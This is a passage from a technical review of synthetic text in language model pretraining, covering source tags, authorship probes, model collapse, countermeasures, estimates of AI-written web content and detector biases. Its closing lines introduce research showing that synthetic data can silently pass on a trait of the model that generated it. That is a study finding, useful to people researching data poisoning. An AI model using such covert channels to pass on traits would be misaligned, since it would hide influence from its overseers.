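Most of these differences are a point or less, and all come from single training runs, although Gao and colleagues estimate that repeated runs would vary little. The labelled model was no better at predicting text in general, with a perplexity of 13.3 compared with 13.2 for the standard model.

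The random strings did as well as the real domains, so the labels only needed to show which documents belonged together. If this also holds for synthetic text, an arbitrary symbol would help as much as the words "written by an AI". But nothing in the training would link an arbitrary symbol to the concept of AI authorship, so the model might still be unable to report what the symbol marks.

The cooldown did not erase what the model had learned about the labels. When Gao and colleagues tested the finished model on common-sense questions without worked examples, it answered 54.7% correctly. Putting the address of a trivia site in front of the questions raised this to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%.

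### When labels weaken inference

A model that is given the source in a label has less need to infer it from the text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels make models worse at this inference, using sentences whose true source they knew. They generated the sentences from artificial grammars that work in five steps. Each step uses one of two sets of rules, so there are 32 possible grammars. A full label has five tokens, one naming the rules used at each step.

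Higuchi and colleagues trained four models, with labels that revealed the rules for none, one, three or all five of the steps. Half of the training sentences carried these labels, and the other half had blanks instead. They then trained linear probes to identify the rules from each model's activations on unlabelled sentences.

After five tokens, the probes performed at about chance on the two models trained with three or five label tokens, but much better on the model trained without labels. By 50 to 100 tokens, the difference had largely disappeared.

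The same pattern appeared when the models had to complete a sentence. This table gives the share of completed sentences that were grammatical:

| Label tokens in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Higuchi and colleagues conclude that labels help with long prompts and hurt with short ones, but the harm is much clearer than the benefit. With one or three label tokens, the gain on long prompts was at most seven percentage points, and with all five there was no reliable gain at any prompt length.

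They explain the harm with the formula from the mixture argument, replacing the source with the label. Training with labels gives a model practice at predicting how text from each source continues, but less practice at inferring the source. The source is easy to infer from a long prompt, so having less practice hardly matters there.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the models' losses. Without labels, the four models' next-token losses differed by no more than 0.0005 at any measured position. A model that infers the grammar less accurately early in a sentence should predict the next few tokens worse. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that better knowledge of each source makes up for worse inference, but the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly at every position. It is also hard to see how the share of grammatical completions could range from 81% to zero across models with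 almost the same loss.

Their results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, whose main tests used long prompts, with five worked examples before each question. Gao's models also finished training with a cooldown, which Higuchi's did not. During a cooldown, a model can learn to infer the source from the text alone, which might reduce the harm.

The grammar study suggests that the position of an authorship label matters. Laubrock put the label after the text, as an answer the model had to give, and the model became better at judging similar texts. A label before the text might have the opposite effect, making a model worse at recognising an unlabelled chatbot reply from its first few words.

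### Tags on text by language models

Very little published work tests this directly by tagging the output of language models in a pretraining corpus. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists ways to use a text's origin against model collapse, such as watermarking synthetic text or using a detector to give it less weight in training. Both methods filter or discount synthetic text, whereas a tag would let the model learn from it as a separate source. Whether tags could prevent collapse is therefore unknown.

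Machine translation is an imperfect guide to training language models, because in back-translation the synthetic text is only the input, and the system learns to produce human-written sentences. A language model trained on chatbot articles learns to produce the chatbot's own words. This is more like forward translation, where Caswell and colleagues found that a tag made no real difference. But Riley and colleagues tagged pairs by the kind of text the system had to produce, and their system learned to write in two distinct styles. These results therefore support tags more as a way to control what a model writes than as a way to improve what it learns.

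Labeling web pages by source is also difficult in practice because nobody has a record of which ones are synthetic. Caswell and colleagues knew which sentences were synthetic because they had made them, and a developer who generates training documents is in the same position. A detector could supply the tags for web pages, as Riley's classifier did, but the model would then learn whatever the detector classifies as synthetic, including its mistakes.

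### The source of a text and the source of a fact

The probes and questions described so far concern the text that a model is reading. A model might also encode the source of what it has learned. Suppose a person types "At what temperature does this compound melt?" A probe for authorship should classify this question as human-written. But the model may have learned the answer from a textbook or from an article by a chatbot, and the question doesn't indicate which. If the source can be identified from the model's activations, that information must come from its weights.

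Whether the text a model is reading is synthetic and whether the model learned a given fact from synthetic text can vary independently. A chatbot may ask about a fact that the model learned from human-written text, or a person may ask about one it learned from synthetic text. A model could recognise synthetic prose very well and still store no record of which of its beliefs came from such prose. Ordinary training does little to encourage such a record, since a fact usually helps to predict later text in the same way wherever the model first met it.

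The tagging experiments show that a source can affect how firmly a model stores a fact. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the token in front of a biography greatly increased how much the model retained. Higuchi and colleagues cite earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who tagged sources by reliability and found that models came to favour the better information during fine-tuning. But a model's weights could reflect a source's influence without recording the source, just as a person may trust a fact because it came from an encyclopedia and later forget where they read it.

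Gao's trivia-site result comes a little closer, because changing the web address changed how well the model answered the same questions. The model may have linked some of its knowledge to particular kinds of website. A simpler explanation is that the address made careful, factual answers more likely, regardless of where the facts came from.

A direct test requires training a model on invented facts from two sources and then asking about them in neutral wording. The facts from each source should be equally plausible and appear equally often and at the same stage of training. Otherwise, a probe might detect how confident the model is or how recently it learned a fact, rather than the source. The probe must also work on facts that were not in its own training data.

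*DebugLM* (2026) describes a way to train a model to report such origins. Each training dataset $s$ receives its own tag $z_s$, a single new token. The model learns in two modes. In the ordinary mode it simply answers a prompt $x$ with a response $y$. In the second mode, a special trigger precedes the prompt, and the model has to give the response and then the tag of the dataset that the example came from. Training minimises the sum of the two losses,

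$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{std}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{debug}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the second mode counts. The tag comes last, so the model can't use it as a shortcut, and has to predict it from the prompt, the response and whatever its weights contain.

A correct tag would still not prove that the model remembers where it learned something. *DebugLM* assigns one tag to a whole dataset, so the model could also infer the tag from topic or style. If one dataset contains medical questions and another contains code, the model can infer the tag from the prompt alone. The datasets may also differ in style, and the model could recognise that style in its own response, which is the same ability as recognising the source of a text. Using two datasets with the same topics and wording but different invented facts would rule out both explanations, because the model could then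 produce the right tag only by storing a link between a fact and its dataset.

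## Recursive training and model collapse

A source tag helps a model learn from a fixed mixture of human-written and synthetic text. But when models train on the output of earlier models, each generation can inherit the errors of the last and add its own. A *generation* here is one cycle of training a model and having it write new training data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that over successive generations, models first lose the *tails* of the original distribution, meaning its rare words, facts and phrasings, and eventually lose most of its variety. The paper called this process *model collapse*.

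### How the tails disappear

Suppose a model learns word frequencies from a corpus of $n$ words and writes a new corpus of the same length by sampling from them. A second model then learns from the new corpus alone, and so on. A word with a frequency of $1/n$ will be missing from the new corpus with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%. If it is missing, the next model gives it zero probability, so no later corpus can contain it.

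More common words last longer, but their frequencies also drift by chance from one corpus to the next. Shumailov and colleagues show that eventually only one word remains, and that each word's chance of being the one left equals its original frequency. A word that made up 1% of the first corpus therefore disappears in 99% of such chains. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to its number of occurrences in the original corpus. A name that occurs five times would last about a hundredth as long as one that occurs 500 times.

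Real language models give unseen words a small probability, which slows their disappearance. But they make errors that a larger sample would not fix. The network may be unable to represent the true distribution, or the training procedure may fail to find the best weights. Shumailov and colleagues point out that such errors can make a model produce text that people would never write, as well as stop producing text that they do.

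### The Gaussian case

The same loss is easy to calculate for a bell curve. Each generation draws $n$ numbers from the current curve and fits a new one to them. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

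The variance estimate is slightly too small on average because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. After $g$ generations, the expected variance is $(1-1/n)^g$ times the original. With $n = 100$, about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes this bias, so the expected variance stays constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. A few chains end up with a very large variance, which keeps the average up while the variance of nearly all the others shrinks. In the example, a typical chain retains about 36% of its variance after 100 generations with the corrected estimate and about 13% with the uncorrected one.

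Variance shrinks slowly when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues put the time for a Gaussian to collapse at roughly $n$ generations for $n$ samples, so a million samples would mean a million rounds of training. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers therefore consider shrinking variance rarely a practical concern, but it also found that the quality and diversity of generated images fell quickly.

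Sampling error narrows the distribution, and so do sampling settings that discard improbable tokens. If the bell curve is cut to its most probable 90% each generation, the variance falls to 62% of its previous value each time, however large the sample. After ten generations, less than 1% of the original variance remains.

### Language models trained on their own output

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then used it to generate a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block of the articles, and trained the next model on these continuations. Perplexity on real articles started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original data stayed in every training set, the models degraded only slightly, though they were also trained for twice as many passes over the data. Later models produced more text to which the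 first model assigned high probability, along with some that the first model would never have produced.

These models wrote by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested how much this choice matters. They used GPT-2 and SmolLM2, a newer model with 360 million parameters. The table gives perplexity on real Wikipedia text after nine generations of training only on the previous generation's continuations:

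| How the models wrote | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any recursive training | 29 | 13 |
| Always the likeliest token | 83 | 90 |
| Beam search | 78 | 89 |
| Sampling from the 50 likeliest tokens | 48 | 19 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 59 | 15 |

Beam search caused severe damage in SmolLM2, while plain sampling caused almost none. The first model collapse experiment used beam search, so it relied on one of the worst methods available. The method also affected how GPT-2 collapsed. Its text became repetitive with most methods, but with plain sampling it became more varied and much less like human writing, because improbable and incoherent passages accumulated.

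Both studies started from pretrained models and had them continue human-written openings, so the models were always exposed to some human text. Neither study shows what would happen if developers repeatedly trained large models from scratch using only earlier models' output.

### Replacing data or accumulating it

In most of these experiments, new synthetic data replaces the old data, but most old text on the internet remains online. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) therefore compared replacement with accumulation, in which each generation trains on the original data and all the synthetic data generated since.

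They analysed linear regression, where a model learns $d$ coefficients from $T$ examples whose answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each fitted model supplies the answers for the next batch of $T$ examples, with fresh noise. Under replacement, earlier work had shown that the expected error after $n$ generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

Under accumulation, batch $i$ makes up only a fraction $1/i$ of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the coefficients by $1/i$ as much, and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error:

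$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The sum never exceeds 1.645, so the error stays bounded however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also describe a case in between, where the training set grows at the same rate but consists entirely of new synthetic data. With 10 coefficients, 111 examples per batch and a noise variance of 1, the first model has an error of 0.1, and the three policies lead to these errors:

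| Training data at generation $n$ | Multiplier | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| One new synthetic batch | $n$ | 10 |
| $n$ new synthetic batches | $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ | 0.52 |
| The real batch and all later synthetic ones | $1 + \tfrac14 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}$ | 0.16 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Loss on held-out stories rose over the generations under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation. In models that generate pictures of faces, however, error still rose slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

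GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the TinyStories collection, so the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic text. In the mathematics of collapse, real data means data from the distribution on which the models are tested, whether or not a person wrote it.

### The reply, and what "collapse" means

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argued that mixing in real data doesn't remove the harm. They also studied regression, but asked what happens as the training set grows while a fixed share $p$ of it stays synthetic. Suppose that the real examples follow one rule, with coefficients $w_1$, and the synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule, $w_2$. With plenty of data, the fitted model settles on the weighted average $(1-p)w_1 + p\,w_2$, which misses the true rule by $p(w_2 - w_1)$. If $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the two rules' answers, the error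 on real data is approximately

$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2,$$

where $n$ is now the total number of examples. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off above zero unless the synthetic share itself goes to zero.

Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, which is true in the sense that improvement eventually stops. But the remaining error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so 1% synthetic data leaves an error only one ten-thousandth as large as training on synthetic data alone.

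The two results use different standards for collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model collapses if its error grows without limit over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues say it collapses if more data stops helping. A model trained on accumulated data collapses only by the second standard. In the example above, its error after 100 generations is 0.16, whereas 100 batches of real data would have reduced it to about 0.001. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also criticizes accumulation because the final model is worse than one trained only on real data.

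Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on children's stories, some of them written by another GPT-2 model. The synthetic stories slowed the models' improvement as the training set grew. The researchers expected a plateau to follow, but they observed only the slowdown.

### Theory since 2025

Recent work mostly specifies when accumulation, fresh data or larger samples are enough to prevent collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats recursive training as a random walk in which each generation moves the model's parameters a random step away from their true values. The variance of the step at generation $t$ is proportional to $1/n_t$, where $n_t$ is the sample size, so the total error stays finite only if the sum of $1/n_t$ is finite. For unbiased estimates, the sample size must therefore grow faster than linearly in $t$. Linear growth gives the slowly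 rising error in the middle row of the table above.

Most of this theory considers a single model, but real models also train on each other's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such a system as a network with an arrow from each model to the models that learn from it. In one of their examples, a model that trains only on its own output collapses. A second collapses because it learns from the first, even though it also has a stable source. A third trains entirely on synthetic text but does not collapse, because the model it learns from has access to stable data.

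This result points to a limit on the usefulness of an authorship direction. A probe that separates synthetic from human-written text doesn't measure whether a source has a connection to reliable data, which is what matters in the network. The probe would label text from both the harmful model and the harmless one as synthetic.

Accumulation can also fail if the pipeline discards important variables before fitting a model. In many statistical analyses, researchers first select the variables that seem most relevant, then fit a model to those. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, show that answers from earlier models can change which variables look relevant. Once the selection drops an important variable, later fitting can't recover it. Accumulating data prevents this only if the important variables still rank highest in the pooled data, since a larger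 sample with the same wrong ranking would lead to the same selection.

Overall measures can hide the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained an image generator on pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A language model might similarly mention a minority dialect as often as before but no longer write it convincingly, though none of these studies tested this.

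*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as generally irreversible. That holds for a chain of models that has lost the original data, but a developer who has kept the data can train on it again.

### How much synthetic text is useful

The theory predicts what happens eventually, but developers need to know what happens at the model and dataset sizes they use. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural data came from Common Crawl's web pages. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced the synthetic data by rephrasing web pages or writing textbook chapters on topics taken from them.

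The table compares the results for models with 1 billion parameters, measured by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and 14 other English collections:

| Training data | Compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | no clear advantage |
| One-third or two-thirds rephrased pages | better |
| Textbooks only | clearly worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks | worse |
| One-third textbooks | better after about 20 billion tokens |

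With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on web pages. The best share of rephrased text tended towards about 30%. Larger models tolerated less synthetic text, and generators with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training data.

Rephrasing probably works better than writing textbooks because a rewritten web page keeps details from the original, such as the name of a village, while a new textbook chapter contains only what the generator learned in training. Kang and colleagues found that words common in the test collections but rare or absent in the training data raised the loss, as would be expected if the training data lacked the tails of the distribution.

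Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages as their baseline, so part of the gain from rephrasing may come from cleaning up bad writing, which ordinary filtering could also do. The experiment shows that a model can benefit from another model's text, but it covers only one generation and doesn't test what happens if that model's own text then trains a successor, and so on.

### Would representing the source protect a model?

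Suppose that a model's activations separate synthetic from human-written text perfectly. Ordinary training still gives every token the same weight, whoever wrote it. If a share $\lambda$ of the training documents is synthetic, the loss is lowest when the model gives each document $x$ the probability

$$p(x) = (1-\lambda)\,p_H(x) + \lambda\,p_M(x),$$

where $p_H$ and $p_M$ are the probabilities that human writers and the earlier language model would produce it. Tracking the source is a good way to compute this mixture, but it doesn't change the mixture. When the model writes freely, a share $\lambda$ of its documents will still resemble the synthetic ones.

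For example, suppose an unusual metaphor occurs in 10 of every 1,000 human-written documents and 1 of every 1,000 synthetic ones. If 30% of the corpus is synthetic, the trained model will use the metaphor in 7.3 of every 1,000 documents. A model that learned the overall frequency without separating the sources would do the same. Representing the source better only helps the model reproduce the mixture more accurately.

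Separating the sources helps a model predict human-written text. Hutter's bound from the mixture argument implies that, over a whole human-written document, an ideal predictor trained on this corpus has at most ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, more log loss than one that knows a person wrote it. A model could therefore have almost normal perplexity on human-written text while its own writing had lost much of its variety, and studies that measure collapse only by perplexity could miss that loss.

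Even that benefit depends on having enough human-written text to learn from. If synthetic documents replace human-written ones, the training data contains fewer examples of rare words and facts. If the only pages that mentioned a fact are gone, the model can't recover it by identifying which of the remaining pages are synthetic. If the whole corpus is synthetic, the model has no human-written text to distinguish.

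Dohmatob and colleagues examined what a developer could gain from knowing which examples are synthetic. They gave the synthetic examples a total weight of $\alpha$ and the real ones $1-\alpha$. Any fixed $\alpha$ above zero leaves an error proportional to $\alpha^2c^2$ that more data doesn't remove. The best $\alpha$ approaches zero as the data grows, so in this setting the developer can use the source labels only to discard nearly all the synthetic data.

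But their regression has to fit a single rule to real and synthetic examples, and nothing in the inputs distinguishes them. If the model received the source as an extra input, it could learn a separate rule for each, and its error on real data would keep falling as the amount of real data grew. Source tags let a language model do this. Without tags, a language model may infer the source from the text itself, which the regression model can't do.

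The model would then have learned to write in both styles, and it would still need a cue to use the human one. A developer could supply a tag or begin the document with a human-written passage. An assistant's conversation format might instead cue the synthetic style, if the model associates that format with chatbot prose. In that case, a model that better distinguished the two sources would write more like earlier chatbots.

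An internal representation of whether text is synthetic can protect a model from collapse only if the training procedure uses it to filter or down-weight text, or if the model relies on that information when generating text.

### Countermeasures

Some countermeasures build such a signal into training. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, use the model's own confidence. They found that a fine-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters gave its own text higher token probabilities than it gave unseen text, while the base model's confidence was about the same on both. Their method, *truncated cross-entropy*, ignores any token that the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold $\gamma$:

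$$\text{loss} = -\ln p \;\;\; (p \le \gamma), \qquad \text{loss} = 0 \;\;\; (p > \gamma)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. In the bell curve example, ignoring all samples within 0.1 standard deviations of the centre raises the variance of the rest by about 9%, which would offset a loss of 8% per generation. Ignoring too many samples makes the variance grow without limit, so the threshold needs tuning.

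Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested the method on Llama and Gemma models over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training data, and the researchers added one new batch of human-written text. The human-written share fell from all of the data to about a sixth. With truncated cross-entropy, the models could train on over 2.3 times more synthetic data before they began to collapse.

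The method filters tokens by the model's confidence and does not identify who wrote them. If a model is almost certain that "the United States of" will continue with "America", the loss ignores that token whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The result is therefore evidence that confidence is a useful training signal, but it provides little evidence about whether the model has a separate representation of authorship.

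Drayson and colleagues used an external detector instead. They trained a small classifier on texts by people and by 27 language models. It had an AUC of 0.99 on familiar kinds of text and 0.94 on new domains with text from a new generator. If $q_i$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that text $i$ is synthetic, the text enters the next training set with a weight proportional to

$$(1-q_i)^b$$

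The exponent $b$ sets how strongly the method favours text that looks human. A text with an estimate of 0.1 is 9 times as likely to be drawn as one with an estimate of 0.9 when $b$ is 1, and 81 times as likely when $b$ is 2. No text can appear more than ten times.

This resampling prevented collapse in GPT-2 and SmolLM2 when human-written text remained in the pool. With equal amounts of human-written and synthetic text, it lowered the final perplexity by 1.5% to 26% compared with training on all the text. The largest reduction was for GPT-2 with plain sampling, where the synthetic text was especially poor.

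Resampling did better than a perfect filter that removed all the synthetic text, and Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen synthetic text is valuable. But the comparison may favour their method, because resampling drew one and a half times as many texts as the pool contained, while the perfect filter left only half the pool.

Other methods select training data without determining whether a person or a model produced it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies checking synthetic examples before a model trains on them. A correct solution to an equation is equally useful whether a person or a model wrote it. Shi and colleagues chose training images that differed widely from one another, which delayed the point at which image generators began to copy their training data. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025),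 Han, Liang and colleagues trained a filter to select samples that pull the estimated parameters back towards their correct values. The filter needs examples already labelled as good, and it has worked only on simple statistical distributions.

None of these collapse studies measured how well each model generation's activations separated synthetic from human-written text. The closest evidence comes from Drayson and colleagues, whose external detector identified unprotected models' text more easily in later generations, as that text became less like human writing. A probe on a fixed model that reads each generation's text would probably show the same trend. It is still unknown whether models trained on more and more synthetic text continue to separate the two sources. Training a new probe on each generation's activations would test this.

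## Synthetic text in training corpora and in tests

In experiments on model collapse, researchers set the synthetic share of the training data in advance. Developers who train on web pages don't know that share and have to estimate it with detectors, whose errors affect both the estimate and any attempt to filter the text.

### How much of the web is synthetic

Many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million of its pages from 2019 to August 2026, and estimates that 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contain text that a language model wrote or edited. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, put the figure at 10% of English pages a month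 earlier. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) examined whole websites and classified 20.9% of those archived between January and July 2026 as mostly machine-written.

Snapshots include many old pages, so the synthetic share of new pages is higher. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used samples from the Internet Archive to estimate that about 35% of new websites were synthetic by mid-2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, reports a share of 50% for new English articles in early 2026, with almost no change over the preceding year. Ahrefs' *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (2025) gives the highest figure, but it counts any page with some AI-generated content and relies on the company's own detector.

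| Study | What it counted | Detector | Human-written text flagged | Synthetic text missed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | all pages, August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | 4.5% of English-only pages, 28.5% of bilingual ones | 27.5% in English, 63.7% in other languages | 24%, corrected |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | about 1% | – | 10% |
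| He and colleagues | English-language sites, 2026 | Binoculars on 15 pages per site | 0.12% of sites | 1.5–2.6% of sites | 20.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | new English websites, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | none in small tests | none in small tests | 35% |
| Graphite | new English articles, early 2026 | average of three commercial detectors | 1.4–1.8% | 0.1–2.0% | 50% |

The error rates in the first row are Open Pangram's. Some of the other error rates are probably too low. Dolezal and colleagues tested only 20 synthetic and 20 human-written texts at each length, and a detector that makes no mistakes on 20 texts could still have an error rate of up to 14%. Graphite measured misses on articles that three models wrote from a summary, with no human editing.

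The first two studies used the same archive and the same main detector, yet they disagree widely. For English-only pages, Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure. One difference is that Pew reports the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues correct for its errors. If a detector flags a share $r$ of all pages, catches a share $d$ of the synthetic ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the human-written ones, the true synthetic share is

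$$p = \frac{r-f}{d-f}$$

With $r$ at 10%, $f$ at 1% and $d$ at 72.5%, the corrected share is 12.6%. The true share would be 32.8% only if the detector caught just 28% of synthetic pages, so missed text alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and their threshold was apparently more sensitive, since it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. The Pew Research Center chose its threshold to match a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3, which agreed with Open Pangram on 96% of pages.

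The correction is more principled than a raw count, but it needs a value for $d$, and nobody has a labelled sample of synthetic web pages from which to measure it, so Visokay and colleagues used benchmarks. Open Pangram caught 36.3% of non-English benchmark texts written by models from around 2023. At that rate, their estimate that 17.0% of non-English pages are synthetic means the detector flagged about 6% of pages, if false alarms are negligible. A newer commercial detector caught 70.8% of the same benchmark texts. If Open Pangram caught that percentage of synthetic web pages, the same flags would imply that only about 9% of non-English pages are synthetic.

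Their second detector, Binoculars, contributes little because, according to their own model, it performed close to chance on individual web pages. He et al. got much better results from it by discarding about four-fifths of the pages, mostly those that were short or had no English prose, and judging each site on 15 of the remaining pages. One of their filters comes from software that developers use to clean training data, so the 20.9% of sites passed an ordinary quality filter.

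The synthetic share also varies a lot across the web. Visokay and colleagues found a share of 27.5% on the sites that other important sites link to least, and 11.6% on the most central ones. The share was 29.5% on .com domains but about 6% on .edu and .gov. A corpus that favours well-connected or institutional sites would contain less synthetic text than the crawl it came from. But the overall share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

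In theory, this growth makes it more useful for a model to track the source of a text. If 24% of a corpus is synthetic and the two sources diverge by 0.05 nats per token, tracking the source reduces an ideal reader's loss by about 0.009 nats per token. This reduction is small, but it is twice what it would be if 10% of the corpus were synthetic. The actual reduction may be smaller, because the 24% includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited.

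### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of a corpus is synthetic, and that a filter removes a share $d$ of the synthetic text and a share $f$ of the human-written text. The synthetic share of what remains is

$$\lambda' = \frac{\lambda(1-d)}{\lambda(1-d) + (1-\lambda)(1-f)}$$

The result depends heavily on the detector. At the strong end, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, describe a detector that caught 99.7% of texts by four recent chat models with 1% false alarms. The last two rows of this table apply Open Pangram's and MELD's error rates to the estimated share for English-only web pages:

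| Synthetic share before | Synthetic text caught | Human-written text lost | Synthetic share after | Human-written share of what the filter removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 4.7% | 60% |
| 32.8% | 72.5% | 4.5% | 12.3% | 11% |
| 32.8% | 99.7% | 1% | 0.1% | 2% |

In the second row, the filter discards a tenth of the human-written text, and most of what it removes is human-written. The last row is optimistic for real web pages, since MELD's AUC was only 0.82 on synthetic text that experts had edited. He et al. estimate that replacing Binoculars with a proprietary detector would make their method more than 300 times as expensive, and they were classifying a tiny fraction of the text a developer would have to filter.

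Running both Open Pangram and Binoculars helps less than one might expect, because the two detectors tend to miss the same texts. On one English benchmark, they missed 28% and 27% of synthetic texts respectively. If their misses were independent, about 8% of the synthetic texts would get past both. Visokay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between the misses, which raises that share to about 13%.

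Filtering removes the synthetic text that a detector recognizes most easily, so the synthetic documents that remain are fewer and have fewer of the usual stylistic cues. A model trained on the filtered corpus should therefore be less likely to learn an authorship direction.

### Which human writing gets misflagged

Filters also remove human-written text unevenly, and length is one clear factor. Li and colleagues set MELD's threshold for a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, but on their validation texts MELD flagged 1.6% of human-written texts overall and 5.5% of those with 192 words or fewer.

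Pages that mix English with another language are also likely to be wrongly flagged as synthetic. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, compared with 4.5% of English-only ones, although hardly any pages that old can be synthetic. The false positives clustered within websites, which suggests that the detector often responded to a site's template instead of its prose.

Formal and formulaic human writing also triggers false alarms. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of earlier findings, reports that the literature sections of academic papers are especially prone to them, and that rates reach up to about 8% for manuscripts from some types of medical journal. But the false-alarm rate can depend more on the detector than on the writing. The small classifier by Morloher and colleagues flagged almost no human-written news articles, but a larger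 one trained on the same question-and-answer data flagged 43% of the articles. After they trained the larger one on a more varied collection, it flagged 0.08%.

The best-known bias is against people writing in a second language. The review describes a 2023 study in which one of seven detectors flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students. That study compared different groups of writers, who may also have differed in topic and purpose. *Style as a Confound* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing 135,389 academic documents before and after professional English editing. If non-native phrasing alone raised the scores, editing should have lowered them. Editing lowered the scores from some of the 13 detectors but raised those from others. The bias therefore differs between detectors, and a polished style can also look synthetic to some of them.

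*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) mentions anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for AI. The evidence is firmer that famous texts that models have memorised are mistaken for AI writing. For instance, the method that He and colleagues used flagged a website that hosts the Bible.

Desai and colleagues found that the newest general-purpose models rarely make such mistakes on longer English texts. But a developer who filters billions of pages with a cheaper detector could lose a disproportionate amount of bilingual, formal and very short writing, and with it some of the variety that the filter was supposed to protect.

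### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Detectors and content filters work on features that a person could in principle notice in a text, such as its style or subject. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that synthetic data can transmit a trait of the model that generated it even when the data has no visible connection to that trait.

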